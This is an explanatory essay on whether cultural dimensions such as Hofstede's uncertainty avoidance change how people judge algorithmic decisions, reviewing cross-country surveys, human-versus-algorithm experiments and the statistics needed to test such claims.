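# Does culture change how people judge algorithmic decisions? The evidence and how to test it

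## What does it mean to say that culture changes how people judge an algorithm's decision?

An algorithmic decision is one that software makes or largely determines about a person, such as whether they get a loan, a job or priority for medical care. For roughly a decade, psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers have studied how people react to such decisions, usually by describing one to volunteers and asking how fair it seems or how much they would trust it. Average answers differ between countries. One cultural explanation is that societies differ in how they regard uncertainty, authority and justice, and that these attitudes affect how people judge decisions software makes about them.

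Suppose a woman asks her bank for a 10,000-euro loan to repair her roof. The bank's software compares her record with those of earlier borrowers, estimates that her chance of default is above the bank's limit, and turns her down. No employee reads her file. She may have several complaints, which researchers try to measure separately.

A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software may think the refusal itself is unfair because a colleague with the same salary and debts got the money. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, calls this a question of distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what and whether equality, merit or need should decide it. She may instead admit that her finances were shaky but object to how the bank reached its decision, perhaps because the software counted her postcode against her or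 because she can't contest the result. Those are complaints about procedural fairness. The review adds informational fairness (whether anyone explained the decision) and interpersonal fairness (whether the bank respected her privacy). Workplace scholars developed these categories to describe how employees judge their employers, and researchers later applied them to software.

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement that a decision, or the process behind it, is just. Computer scientists also use "fairness" for statistical properties, such as approving the same share of men and women. A lender's software can meet such a standard even if applicants think its decisions are unfair.

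Trust is the willingness to depend on a decision-maker despite the risk of a bad outcome, and reliance is actually depending on it. If the woman applies to the same bank next year only because no other bank serves her town, she is relying on it with little trust. Starke and colleagues report several studies in which people who thought a system was fair also trusted its recommendations more, but one study found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust. The studies also use different measures. Seven of the 39 asked a single question such as "how fair was this?", while 16 adapted questionnaires that psychologists had written for human decision-makers. If Brazilians and Germans differ on one of these measures, they may not differ on the others.

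### Where the cultural dimensions come from

"Culture" is too vague a term to put into a statistical model, so most researchers who want to model it use cultural dimensions, which are scales for placing whole societies or the values of individual people. The best-known set comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Between 1967 and 1973 the computer company IBM surveyed its employees around the world about their work, and Hofstede compared the national averages. The data were attractive because the respondents shared an employer and did similar jobs, which left nationality as one of the main differences between them. In 1980 Hofstede published four dimensions: power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism and masculinity. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later, from other surveys.

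Each country receives one number per dimension, its country score, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100. Some scores have exceeded 100. In Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix*, Greece originally scored 112 on uncertainty avoidance and Malaysia 104 on power distance. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* compares maps of the scores to rough climate maps, with much variation inside each country, and adds that the numbers "do not really 'mean' anything" apart from the worldwide pattern. Critics have raised much stronger objections to the scores.

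Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept unequal power. One of the IBM survey questions used to measure it was how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. If this applies to the loan, people used to unequal power would take a bank's refusal more calmly, whether a person or an algorithm issued it.

Uncertainty avoidance is harder to define. The usual definition combines how threatened members of a society feel by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations with how much they want rules to settle them. Geert Hofstede describes the dimension as anxiety and distrust in the face of the unknown, and says that it has nothing to do with following rules. Yet the IBM index drew on three questions: how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, how long they meant to stay with the company, and whether they agreed that company rules should not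 be broken even when the employee thinks it would serve the company (the sample item in James Madison University's *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions*). A country could therefore score high because its employees were tense or because they held to the rules. This ambiguity matters for judgements of software, because an anxious person might dislike an unfamiliar decision-maker, while a person who values rules might welcome one that applies them identically to everyone.

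The main rival to Hofstede's framework comes from GLOBE, a research programme that Robert House founded in 1991. Its investigators surveyed over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures. GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* lists nine dimensions, two of which, power distance and uncertainty avoidance, share their names with Hofstede's. GLOBE defines power distance much as Hofstede does, as the acceptance of authority, power differences and status privileges. It defines uncertainty avoidance as the extent to which a society relies on norms, rules and procedures to make the future more predictable. The investigators asked about everything twice, once about how things are in the manager's society and once about how they should be. For uncertainty avoidance, societies that score higher on the first measure tend to score lower on the second, so managers who report few rules tend to want more of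 them.

Whether a country counts as "high in uncertainty avoidance" can depend on whose scores a researcher uses. Alipour (2019) notes in *The conceptual difference really matters* that Hofstede's and GLOBE's measures correlate negatively and capture distinct concepts, although many researchers have substituted one for the other. The University of Queensland Business School gave an example in 2010, when it announced a comparison of the two frameworks by Sunil Venaik and Paul Brewer. One researcher had used Hofstede's scores and concluded that the most corrupt countries were the highest in uncertainty avoidance, while another project had used GLOBE's and concluded the opposite. Any claim that uncertainty avoidance shapes reactions to algorithms therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

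### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are different things

People often confuse uncertainty avoidance with two concepts from economics, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with known odds and the same average payoff. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a gamble with known odds to a comparable one with unknown odds. Both are preferences between options, and an experimenter can measure them by offering bets.

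l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the Charts*, did this for ambiguity with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students bet on draws from two urns of eight balls. In the transparent urn the balls carried the numbers 1 to 8, once each. In the opaque urn every ball also carried a number from 1 to 8, but some numbers might be missing and others might occur several times. For each bet the researchers found the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a student regarded as just as good as the bet. The ambiguity premium is then

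(certainty equivalent with known odds − certainty equivalent with unknown odds) ÷ (higher prize − lower prize).

A hypothetical student might value a chance to win 20 euros at 11 euros when the urn is transparent and at 9 euros when it is opaque. The student's premium is then (11 − 9) ÷ 20 = 0.10, about the average in Belgium. This student would accept a chance of winning ten percentage points lower to avoid the unknown odds.

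For gains, l'Haridon and colleagues found that students in every country were ambiguity averse on average. Countries differed only slightly. About 84 per cent of the variation was between the same student's answers to different bets, and nearly all the rest was between students within a country. This fits poorly with the idea that ambiguity aversion is a national trait, and is a good reason not to use it to represent a cultural dimension.

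The concepts overlap somewhat, but they are not the same. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed people in 53 countries and found that attitudes to risk varied with Hofstede's individualism and uncertainty avoidance as well as with economic conditions. Rieger (2020), in *Uncertainty avoidance, loss aversion and stock market participation*, measured uncertainty avoidance, ambiguity aversion and loss aversion (the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain) separately in more than 2,000 participants in East Asia and Europe. Among people from the same country with the same loss aversion, those higher in uncertainty avoidance were less willing to invest in stocks. The partial correlation was small, about −0.11, but it would have been close to zero if uncertainty avoidance were the same thing as loss aversion.

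The roof loan illustrates the differences between the three fairly well. Risk aversion affects whether the woman wants to borrow at all. Ambiguity aversion might deter her from using a bank that doesn't publish its approval rates. Uncertainty avoidance concerns her unease about being judged by an unfamiliar kind of decision-maker, and her wish for settled rules about how it judges her. She can feel that unease even when she has no bet to accept or decline.

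### Three claims of rising strength

"Culture changes how people judge algorithms" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that average judgments differ between countries. If people in one country rate the loan software at 4.0 out of 7 on average, people in another rate it at 3.5, and the samples are good, then the countries differ, but this doesn't show that culture is the reason. The second country may be poorer, or its newspapers may have spent the year covering a scandal about software in the benefits office.

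A stronger claim about culture is that the differences follow a cultural dimension, so that countries' ratings of the software vary with, for example, their scores on Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance. This could easily be false even if countries differ for cultural reasons. For instance, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms* that Shinto and Buddhist traditions, which grant spirit or standing to non-human things, make machines easier to accept than Western traditions that set humans apart. That would be a cultural effect that doesn't depend on Hofstede's dimensions. And even if ratings did vary with uncertainty avoidance, people in high-scoring countries might judge every decision more harshly, including those of a human loan officer.

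Only the strongest version of the claim requires that the cultural dimension change how people react to algorithms in particular, beyond any effect on how they react to decisions in general. To test it, researchers need ratings of the same decision attributed to an algorithm and to a human. The human–algorithm gap is the human's rating minus the algorithm's, and researchers check whether this gap changes with culture.

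An invented example, with ratings out of 7, makes the difference plain.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Human–algorithm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose that B is the country higher in uncertainty avoidance. A researcher who asked only about the algorithm would find a rating of 3.5 in B and 4.0 in A, and might report that uncertainty avoidance makes people more critical of algorithms. But people in B also rate the human lower, at 4.0 compared with 5.0 in A. Replacing the human with an algorithm therefore lowers approval by only 0.5 in B, half the drop in A. If people in B had rated the algorithm at 3.0 instead, the drop would have been 1.0 in both countries, and the only difference would have been that people in B gave lower ratings to both decision-makers.

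Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one thing (who decides) depends on another (the cultural dimension). In a simple model,

rating = a + b·H + c·U + d·(H × U),

where H is 1 for a human decision and 0 for an algorithmic one, and U is uncertainty avoidance. Subtract the algorithm's rating from the human's and a and c drop out, which leaves a gap of b + d·U. The general severity of a country's judges sits in c. The title question is about d. If we set U to 0 for country A and 1 for country B, the invented ratings give c = −0.5 and d = −0.5. The negative c is the lower rating of the algorithm in B, and the negative d is the smaller gap.

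Comparing only two countries can't show that culture causes the difference, because A and B will differ in many other ways. The subtraction also assumes that half a point means the same thing in both places. The gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm can shrink because people think well of the algorithm or because they think badly of the human. Starke and colleagues describe an American experiment on policing in which Black participants rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers.

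### Most of the evidence comes from the West

Researchers can detect an interaction with culture only by running comparable studies in several cultures, and for a long time they mostly didn't. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States, two each in Britain and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four collected data in more than one country, and five didn't state where their participants lived. Starke and colleagues searched in March 2021 and included only work in English, which probably makes the imbalance look somewhat larger than it was. Fourteen of the studies directly compared human and algorithmic decisions, and their results conflicted. There were so few non-Western samples among them that researchers could hardly test whether culture explained the differences.

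Yam and colleagues found much the same two years later across research on robots, algorithms and AI. Most of it used participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, although many of the machines were used mainly in Asia. Of the direct comparisons of East and West that they cite, some found warmer reactions to machines in the East and others found warmer reactions in the West. They also mention a field experiment in which Chinese workers thought it fairer when an algorithm assigned their tasks than when a person did. That is a human–algorithm gap below zero, but without the same experiment in a second country, we can't tell whether Chinese culture contributed to it.

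## How much do people's views of automated decisions differ between countries?

Large international surveys now give a fair idea of how much people's views differ between countries, although most pollsters have asked about AI in general and not about decisions it makes.

In a project with Microsoft, Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall but that worry is high in Western countries. According to *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, 90 per cent of people in China and 87 per cent in Kenya reported positive emotions about AI, while 74 per cent of Americans said it worried them. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States,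 Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

These percentages are not points on a single scale. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion because people in trial interviews objected to choosing between hope and worry. A Chinese respondent could therefore report being both happy and worried. Most people in the trial interviews also took "AI" to mean chatbots, and Gallup's final questionnaire defines it by uses such as writing text and answering questions. The trust question covers only whether AI gives accurate information, so someone could trust a chatbot's explanation of mortgages and still object to software refusing her one.

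Other pollsters also found more unease in rich countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a separate 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center in which concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 39 per cent of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57 per cent in emerging ones. These averages don't show how much people in the same country disagree with each other, so it's hard to say whether the 18-point gap is large.

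### Dividing the variation between countries and people

The usual statistic for this is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in answers that lies between countries:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries).

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in people's answers that lies between countries. It is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer. Suppose people rate the fairness of loan software from 1 to 7. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.4 for country averages and 1.5 for ratings within each country, the intraclass correlation is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 2.25), or about 0.07.

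Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, calculated how much people's views differ between countries. They used data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask people in their own countries a common set of questions. Between 41,500 and 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered each of three questions: how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, how comfortable they would be travelling in a driverless car, and how comfortable they would be having a robot perform a medical operation on them.

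Differences between countries accounted for about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest was between people in the same country. The country averages still differed widely. About 43 per cent of Finns were worried about jobs, compared with about 82 per cent of Filipinos and an average of 60 per cent across the countries.

How a country compared with others also depended on the question. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to the average on robotic surgery. Japanese and South Korean respondents were relatively comfortable with both the cars and the surgery. The Philippines was the most concerned country on all three questions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a country has one general attitude to machines, although a cultural dimension might still matter for some uses and not others.

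None of the three questions concerns an algorithmic decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The question about driverless cars, for example, may measure fear of a crash. The institutes also collected their data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some respondents may have answered before most people had tried a chatbot and others after years of using one. Some of the 5 to 7 per cent could therefore be due to the interview date rather than the country.

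### Surveys about handing decisions to software

Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, asked about uses much closer to decisions about people. They told respondents that a government might use an algorithm to replace a human in choosing whose taxes to audit, which small businesses get a loan, who goes first in a hospital waiting room or who receives extra student aid. Respondents then saw eight reasons for this, such as reducing fraud or keeping officials' biases out of decisions, and said whether each was acceptable. The researchers counted "not sure" as a no.

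The 16,911 complete responses came from Canada in 2019 and 15 European countries in spring 2020. Across the whole sample, 55.6 per cent of respondents accepted at least five of the eight reasons. The figure was lowest in France, at 44.3 per cent, and highest in Italy, at 67.2 per cent. Views differed much more within countries. Across the whole sample, 19 per cent of respondents accepted every reason and 19 per cent accepted none. In Denmark, 27.3 per cent rejected all eight, while 13.6 per cent accepted them all.

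Sidhu and colleagues attribute only about 2 per cent of the variance to differences between countries. They also say that age, education, gender and income explain most of the cross-country variation. I find the second claim harder to believe, because these characteristics can explain a gap between two countries only if the populations differ in them. Women accepted fewer reasons than men, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but women make up about half the population everywhere. Highly educated people accepted 0.08 more than less educated people. If one country had 20 percentage points more highly educated people than another (an invented figure), its average would be higher by 0.016, or about an eighth of one reason. Effects this small probably can't account for most of a 23-point gap between France and Italy. Most of the disagreement lies between individuals, but this doesn't mean that individuals'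 age or schooling explains why the countries differ.

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, drew a much stronger conclusion about countries. They analysed a summer 2023 online survey in which 30,994 people in 35 countries said whether they would let AI take on each of four roles. For the role of doctor, the statement was "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor." The percentages who agreed varied widely.

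| Role given to AI | Average of countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 75.7 | 50.8 | 89.2 |
| Adviser on a minor mental health problem | 60.6 | 33.0 | 85.9 |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8 | 24.9 | 77.4 |
| Doctor making a diagnosis | 45.3 | 25.6 | 71.3 |

Yankouskaya and colleagues then adjusted for respondents' gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. The variance between countries fell by about 28 per cent, from 0.75 to 0.54 on the log-odds scale (explained below). The highest and lowest countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were towards the top, and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom towards the bottom.

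Trust in online information was the strongest of the six predictors. For the AI doctor, predicted willingness rose from 30 per cent among people with fairly low trust to 55 per cent among people with fairly high trust (one standard deviation below and above the mean). The adjusted gap between the highest and lowest countries was at least as large as this 25-point difference between individuals.

Yankouskaya and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that national context has an independent influence, and suggest that strict social norms might make people in some countries more willing to delegate. But they didn't measure norms, wealth or institutions, and they acknowledge that the survey wasn't designed to explain differences between countries. Online samples often overrepresent city dwellers and educated people, perhaps more in some countries than in others. The adjustment could also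 have removed some of culture's influence. For example, if people in one country trust what they read online because of their upbringing, holding trust constant hides a cultural effect. The 0.54 is best read as the variation that those six characteristics leave unexplained, which may understate or overstate the part due to culture.

France was near the bottom in both this survey and Sidhu and colleagues', which suggests that at least some national differences persist across different questions and years. But Egyptians were among the most willing to give these roles to AI in 2023, while Egypt is one of the three countries where Gallup found more negative than positive feelings in 2026. Opinion may have changed in three years, or the two surveys may have sampled different groups of Egyptians. Some may also dislike AI but accept an AI doctor because human doctors are scarce.

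### Why a small share of the variation can mean a large gap

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that country matters little, while Yankouskaya and colleagues find that it strongly influences people's views. Their results are still compatible with each other and with the shares of 5 to 7 per cent that Bautista and colleagues report.

Differences between countries account for about 8 per cent of the variance in Yankouskaya and colleagues' study. Their model implies a total variance of about 6.85 after adjustment, of which countries contribute 0.54. The intraclass correlation they report, 0.52, looks many times larger than the other figures because it also counts lasting differences between respondents, each of whom judged four roles.

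To see how large a gap such a share implies, we need the model that researchers usually fit to yes-or-no answers. If p is the proportion of people in a country who are worried, then the log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)). They equal 0 when half the people are worried and rise as more people are. The simplest multilevel logistic model is

log-odds in a country = overall average + that country's deviation.

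The deviations have a standard deviation s across countries. The model treats each yes or no as the visible result of a hidden attitude that varies continuously between people, and it fixes the variance of this attitude within a country at π² ÷ 3, or about 3.29. It follows that

intraclass correlation = s² ÷ (s² + 3.29).

An intraclass correlation of 0.06, the middle of Bautista and colleagues' range, gives s² = 3.29 × 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.21, so s is about 0.46. If a question splits the average country evenly, its log-odds there are 0. A country two standard deviations above the average then has log-odds of 0.92, which corresponds to 71 per cent, and a country two standard deviations below has 29 per cent. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of countries lie between these two. The same calculation for other values gives the following ranges.

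| Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation of countries (log-odds) | Countries two standard deviations below and above 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 37 and 63 per cent |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 30 and 70 per cent |
| 0.06 | 0.46 | 29 and 71 per cent |
| 0.08 | 0.53 | 26 and 74 per cent |

The observed ranges fit these fairly well. For the question about jobs, where the average was 60 per cent, an intraclass correlation of 0.06 puts most countries between about 38 and 79 per cent. Bautista and colleagues found a range from 43 to 82. Sidhu and colleagues' 2 per cent, applied around their overall figure of 55.6, gives a range from 43 to 68, and the real one ran from 44.3 to 67.2. That match is partly luck, since their model was linear and predicted the number of reasons accepted, not whether someone accepted a majority. For Yankouskaya and colleagues, 8 per cent would allow a gap of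 almost 50 points on an evenly split question, so their adjusted gap of nearly 30 is if anything modest. (A given difference in log-odds moves the percentages less when most people already agree, as they did about the companion.)

The share looks so small because variances are squares. The square root of 0.06 is about 0.24, so when countries account for 6 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation between countries is about a quarter of the standard deviation across everyone. A 42-point gap between two countries also leaves a lot of disagreement within each. In the country at 71 per cent, 29 per cent of people agree with the other country's majority.

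The relevant figure depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to automate benefit claims would want to know whether 29 or 71 per cent of its citizens object. A bank trying to predict whether a particular customer will object would learn little from the customer's nationality.

### The most that a cultural dimension could explain

A country score is the same for everyone in a country, so it can't explain why two Italians disagree. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that lies between countries, is therefore the most that any country score could explain. If that share is 6 per cent, Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index can explain at most 6 per cent of the variation.

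No cultural dimension is likely to explain all the variation between countries, because countries also differ in wealth, politics and much else. Explaining a quarter of it would be a respectable result, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between the dimension and the countries' average attitudes. The dimension would then explain 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent, of the total variation in people's attitudes. The correlation between a person's attitude and their country's score would be the square root of 0.015, about 0.12.

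The effect would still be visible in comparisons between whole countries. On an evenly split question, such a dimension would predict about 39 per cent agreement in a country two standard deviations below the dimension's average and 61 per cent in a country two standard deviations above it. Researchers could therefore describe the same data by reporting either that the dimension explains 1.5 per cent of the variation or that agreement in these two countries differs by 22 points.

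The ceiling depends on which countries are in the sample. Sidhu and colleagues' figure might have been higher if they had added Egypt and India to 15 European countries and Canada. Careless or changeable answers also lower the ceiling, because they count as variation within countries. If half of the within-country variance in the invented loan ratings were noise of this kind, removing it would raise their intraclass correlation from about 0.07 to about 0.12. Such noise could be large, since most of the variation in ambiguity aversion in the urn bets described earlier was between the same student's answers to different bets.

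The ceiling also doesn't apply to values measured person by person. Researchers who ask participants how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity can use the answers to explain differences within a country, where over 90 per cent of the variation lies. If uncertainty avoidance works through personal values, its effect on individuals could be much larger than 1.5 per cent.

Respondents in all these surveys rated software or AI on its own and weren't asked to judge the same decision made by a human, so the results don't show how much the gap between ratings of humans and algorithms varies between countries. That gap could vary less than the ratings of software do, or more. For example, people in two countries might both rate loan software 4 out of 7, but rate a human loan officer 5 in one country and 3 in the other.

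## Does the preference for a human decision-maker vary from country to country?

Researchers have rarely asked people in more than one country to compare a human with an algorithm, and the few who have measured different things, including choices, trust and fear. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants, and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the ratings of a human are above the average rating of the AI. The aversion varied with the domain and with what experimenters called the AI. Because the average is small, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two countries could mean that people in one of them have no preference on average.

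### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving a serious risk, to nationally representative samples in six countries and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide. In every country, a strong majority chose the human.

Kaiser and colleagues also varied what they told participants. A short account of the human's expertise raised the majority for the human by 3 percentage points, and a short account of the data behind the algorithm lowered it by 11. Giving both lowered it by 8, the sum of the separate effects. Participants' choices were also correlated with their past experience with algorithms. Those with good experiences preferred the algorithm after reading about its data.

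A forced choice is especially useful for comparing countries because someone who rates every decision-maker harshly still has to pick one, so a country's general severity can't be mistaken for dislike of algorithms. But it doesn't record how strongly each person prefers their choice. Majorities can also differ widely in size. If 60 per cent of people chose the human in one country and 85 per cent did in another, both countries would have a majority for the human.

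Two of the same researchers had earlier reported a different result. In the preliminary findings of *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), people who knew nothing about the human or the algorithm were about equally divided between the two. The later scenarios may have been more frightening, or the earlier groups less typical of the public. Either way, a researcher who compared one country's result from 2023 with another's from 2025 could easily mistake a change of scenarios or samples for a cultural difference.

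Studies of moral and medical advice also found similar preferences across countries. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally said they trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than the best overall outcome. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a survey of people with heart disease, found low support for delegating decisions to algorithms in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

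None of these studies tests a cultural dimension. Kaiser and colleagues compared countries but emphasized information and experience, and the survey of heart patients didn't include culture in its analysis. The results suggest that a preference for human decision-makers is common in many countries when the stakes are high, but they don't show whether it is stronger where people avoid uncertainty or accept unequal power.

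### Human and AI experts in India and the OECD

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few experiments that measured trust in both human and algorithmic advisers and also recorded what people did. They recruited 302 people in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. About 73 per cent of the OECD participants were from Europe and 23 per cent from North America.

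Participants played the operator of a drone system. Some had to save as many people as possible in a rescue, and others had to minimize deaths while stopping a terrorist attack. For each decision they had 30 seconds to choose among three options, which traded the expected number of lives saved against the chance of saving anyone. An expert either recommended an option or chose one that the participant could override. Everyone made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order.

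Participants then rated their capacity trust in the expert (whether it was reliable and capable) and their moral trust (whether it was sincere and ethical). They also rated how responsible the expert was for the outcome, from 1 to 7. The averages and human–algorithm gaps below come from Agrawal and colleagues' regressions without control variables.

| | OECD: AI | OECD: human | OECD: gap | India: AI | India: human | India: gap |
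|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 5.66 | 5.14 | −0.52 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 0.24 |
| Moral trust | 4.35 | 4.98 | 0.63 | 4.99 | 5.64 | 0.65 |
| Responsibility | 2.60 | 4.30 | 1.70 | 4.49 | 5.10 | 0.61 |

OECD participants thought the AI more capable than the human, while Indians thought the human slightly more capable. The gap between the two ratings differed by 0.76 points across the groups, and this interaction accounted for about 2.7 per cent of the variation in capacity trust. For moral trust, the gap was nearly the same in both groups. Indians gave both experts higher moral ratings, by about two thirds of a point, so this national difference was not specific to AI.

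The difference in capacity trust didn't carry over to behaviour. Participants in both groups rejected the expert's advice about half the time, with almost no difference between human and AI experts. Trust ratings like these may therefore be a poor guide to whether government officials will follow software.

The samples also differed greatly. The Indian participants were 35 years old on average, compared with 25 in the OECD group. Only 24 per cent of them were women, compared with 58 per cent, and 81 per cent had studied mathematics, compared with 36 per cent. The two groups also came from different recruitment platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific. When Agrawal and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and several attitudes, the difference in the gap stayed at 0.76.

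That result was inevitable because each person rated both experts, so anything that raises or lowers all of a person's ratings equally drops out when we subtract one from the other. Adding a person's age to the model in this way can change the estimated level of trust but not the estimated gap. It remains possible that older men with a mathematical education trust human experts relatively more wherever they live. To find out whether age explains why the gap is different in India, a researcher has to let the gap itself vary with age.

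Agrawal and colleagues cite Hofstede's finding that India is more collectivist than Western countries. They suggest that Indians therefore spread responsibility over everyone involved, including the AI and the people who programmed and sold it. Indian participants did hold the programmers and sellers more responsible, by 1.31 and 1.10 points. But the experiment didn't measure collectivism, which the researchers used afterwards to explain a difference between two populations.

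### In China and the United States, it depends which human

Whether people prefer a human also depends on who the human is. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate the trustworthiness of various people and machines from 1 to 5. Participants were aged 18 to 50 and recruited online. The people they rated fell into three groups: intimate (family, familiar relatives and close friends), intermediate (unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends) and distant (strangers). The machines were AI with a physical body, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, and AI without one, such as a chatbot.

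The figures below are the differences between participants' trust in AI and their trust in each group of people, in standard deviations of that difference. Positive figures mean that participants trusted the AI more.

| | China: embodied AI | China: disembodied AI | US: embodied AI | US: disembodied AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with intimate group | −0.70 | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.97 |
| Compared with intermediate group | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
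| Compared with strangers | 1.72 | 1.44 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Both Chinese and American participants trusted AI less than the people closest to them and more than strangers. The countries differed mainly in how much more participants trusted AI than people outside their closest circle. The gap in trust between embodied AI and strangers was about twice as large in China (1.72) as in the United States (0.87). These figures depend on how much participants within each country varied as well as on the difference in points, but they are too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation with samples of this size.

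The results don't easily extend to decisions about loans or medical priority. A loan officer is a stranger to most applicants but has training, rules to follow and an employer, so someone who distrusts strangers in the street could still prefer a loan officer to the bank's software. The examples of AI were also rather muddled. Participants read that household smart speakers were embodied but that Tmall Genie, a Chinese brand of smart speaker, was disembodied.

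Zhang and colleagues also propose that trust in embodied AI involves different psychological processes in the two countries. In the Chinese sample, people's general tendency to trust others linked their past experience of being deceived to their trust in embodied AI, much as it did for trust in other people. The American sample showed no such link for AI. Zhang and colleagues infer that Chinese participants may judge embodied AI as they judge people, while Americans treat it as a tool. I don't think the American result supports much of a conclusion. The four questions about the tendency to trust had a reliability coefficient of 0.72 in China but only 0.26 in the United States (it nears 1 when answers to the questions go together). With a measure that noisy, the same process could be present in the American sample and go undetected.

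Zhang and colleagues chose the two countries as typical examples of individualist and collectivist cultures. But they didn't measure individualism or collectivism in the participants, so they too compared countries and offered a cultural explanation without testing it directly.

### Countries may differ in the reasons for the preference

Some people dislike algorithms because they worry that the software will overlook whatever is unusual about their own case, a problem called uniqueness neglect. A bank customer, for example, might think that her bank's software can't understand why she missed two payments during a divorce. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis that fits this worry. People preferred AI only if they thought that it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't need to be tailored to the individual.

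Liu, Kirshner and Lim (2023), in *Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?*, took up the question of whether uniqueness neglect and familiarity with algorithms drive aversion equally across countries. The question matters because a smaller gap could arise in two ways. Suppose that people in country A have an average worry of 5 out of 7, and that each point of worry adds 0.2 to the gap between their ratings of the human and the algorithm. If nothing else contributes, the gap is 1.0. In country B it might be 0.5 because people worry half as much, or because they worry just as much but each point adds only 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

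In the first situation, a bank could respond by taking more account of personal circumstances in country A. In the second, the same reform would increase acceptance less in country B, even though people there worry just as much. Researchers can't tell the two situations apart by comparing only the average gaps.

Uniqueness neglect and familiarity aren't cultural dimensions. A researcher would have to measure individualism as well as uniqueness neglect to show that people in individualist countries worry more about being treated as a number. Familiarity may depend more on which systems banks and hospitals have installed than on people's values.

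### Why two countries can't identify a cultural dimension

Any two countries differ in many ways, and each of those ways can explain a single difference between them equally well. Suppose that the human–algorithm gap is 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in China (invented figures again). In Hofstede's data matrix, the United States and China score 91 and 20 on individualism, 40 and 80 on power distance, and 46 and 30 on uncertainty avoidance. With only two countries, a straight line fits perfectly whichever score is used. A researcher could report that the gap rises by 0.007 for every point of individualism, but could just as well attribute the difference to power distance or uncertainty avoidance.

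The three explanations come apart only when we use them to predict the gap somewhere else. Here is what each line implies for Japan.

| Dimension | United States | China | Japan | Predicted gap in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 91 | 20 | 46 | 0.68 |
| Power distance | 40 | 80 | 54 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 | 92 | 2.44 |

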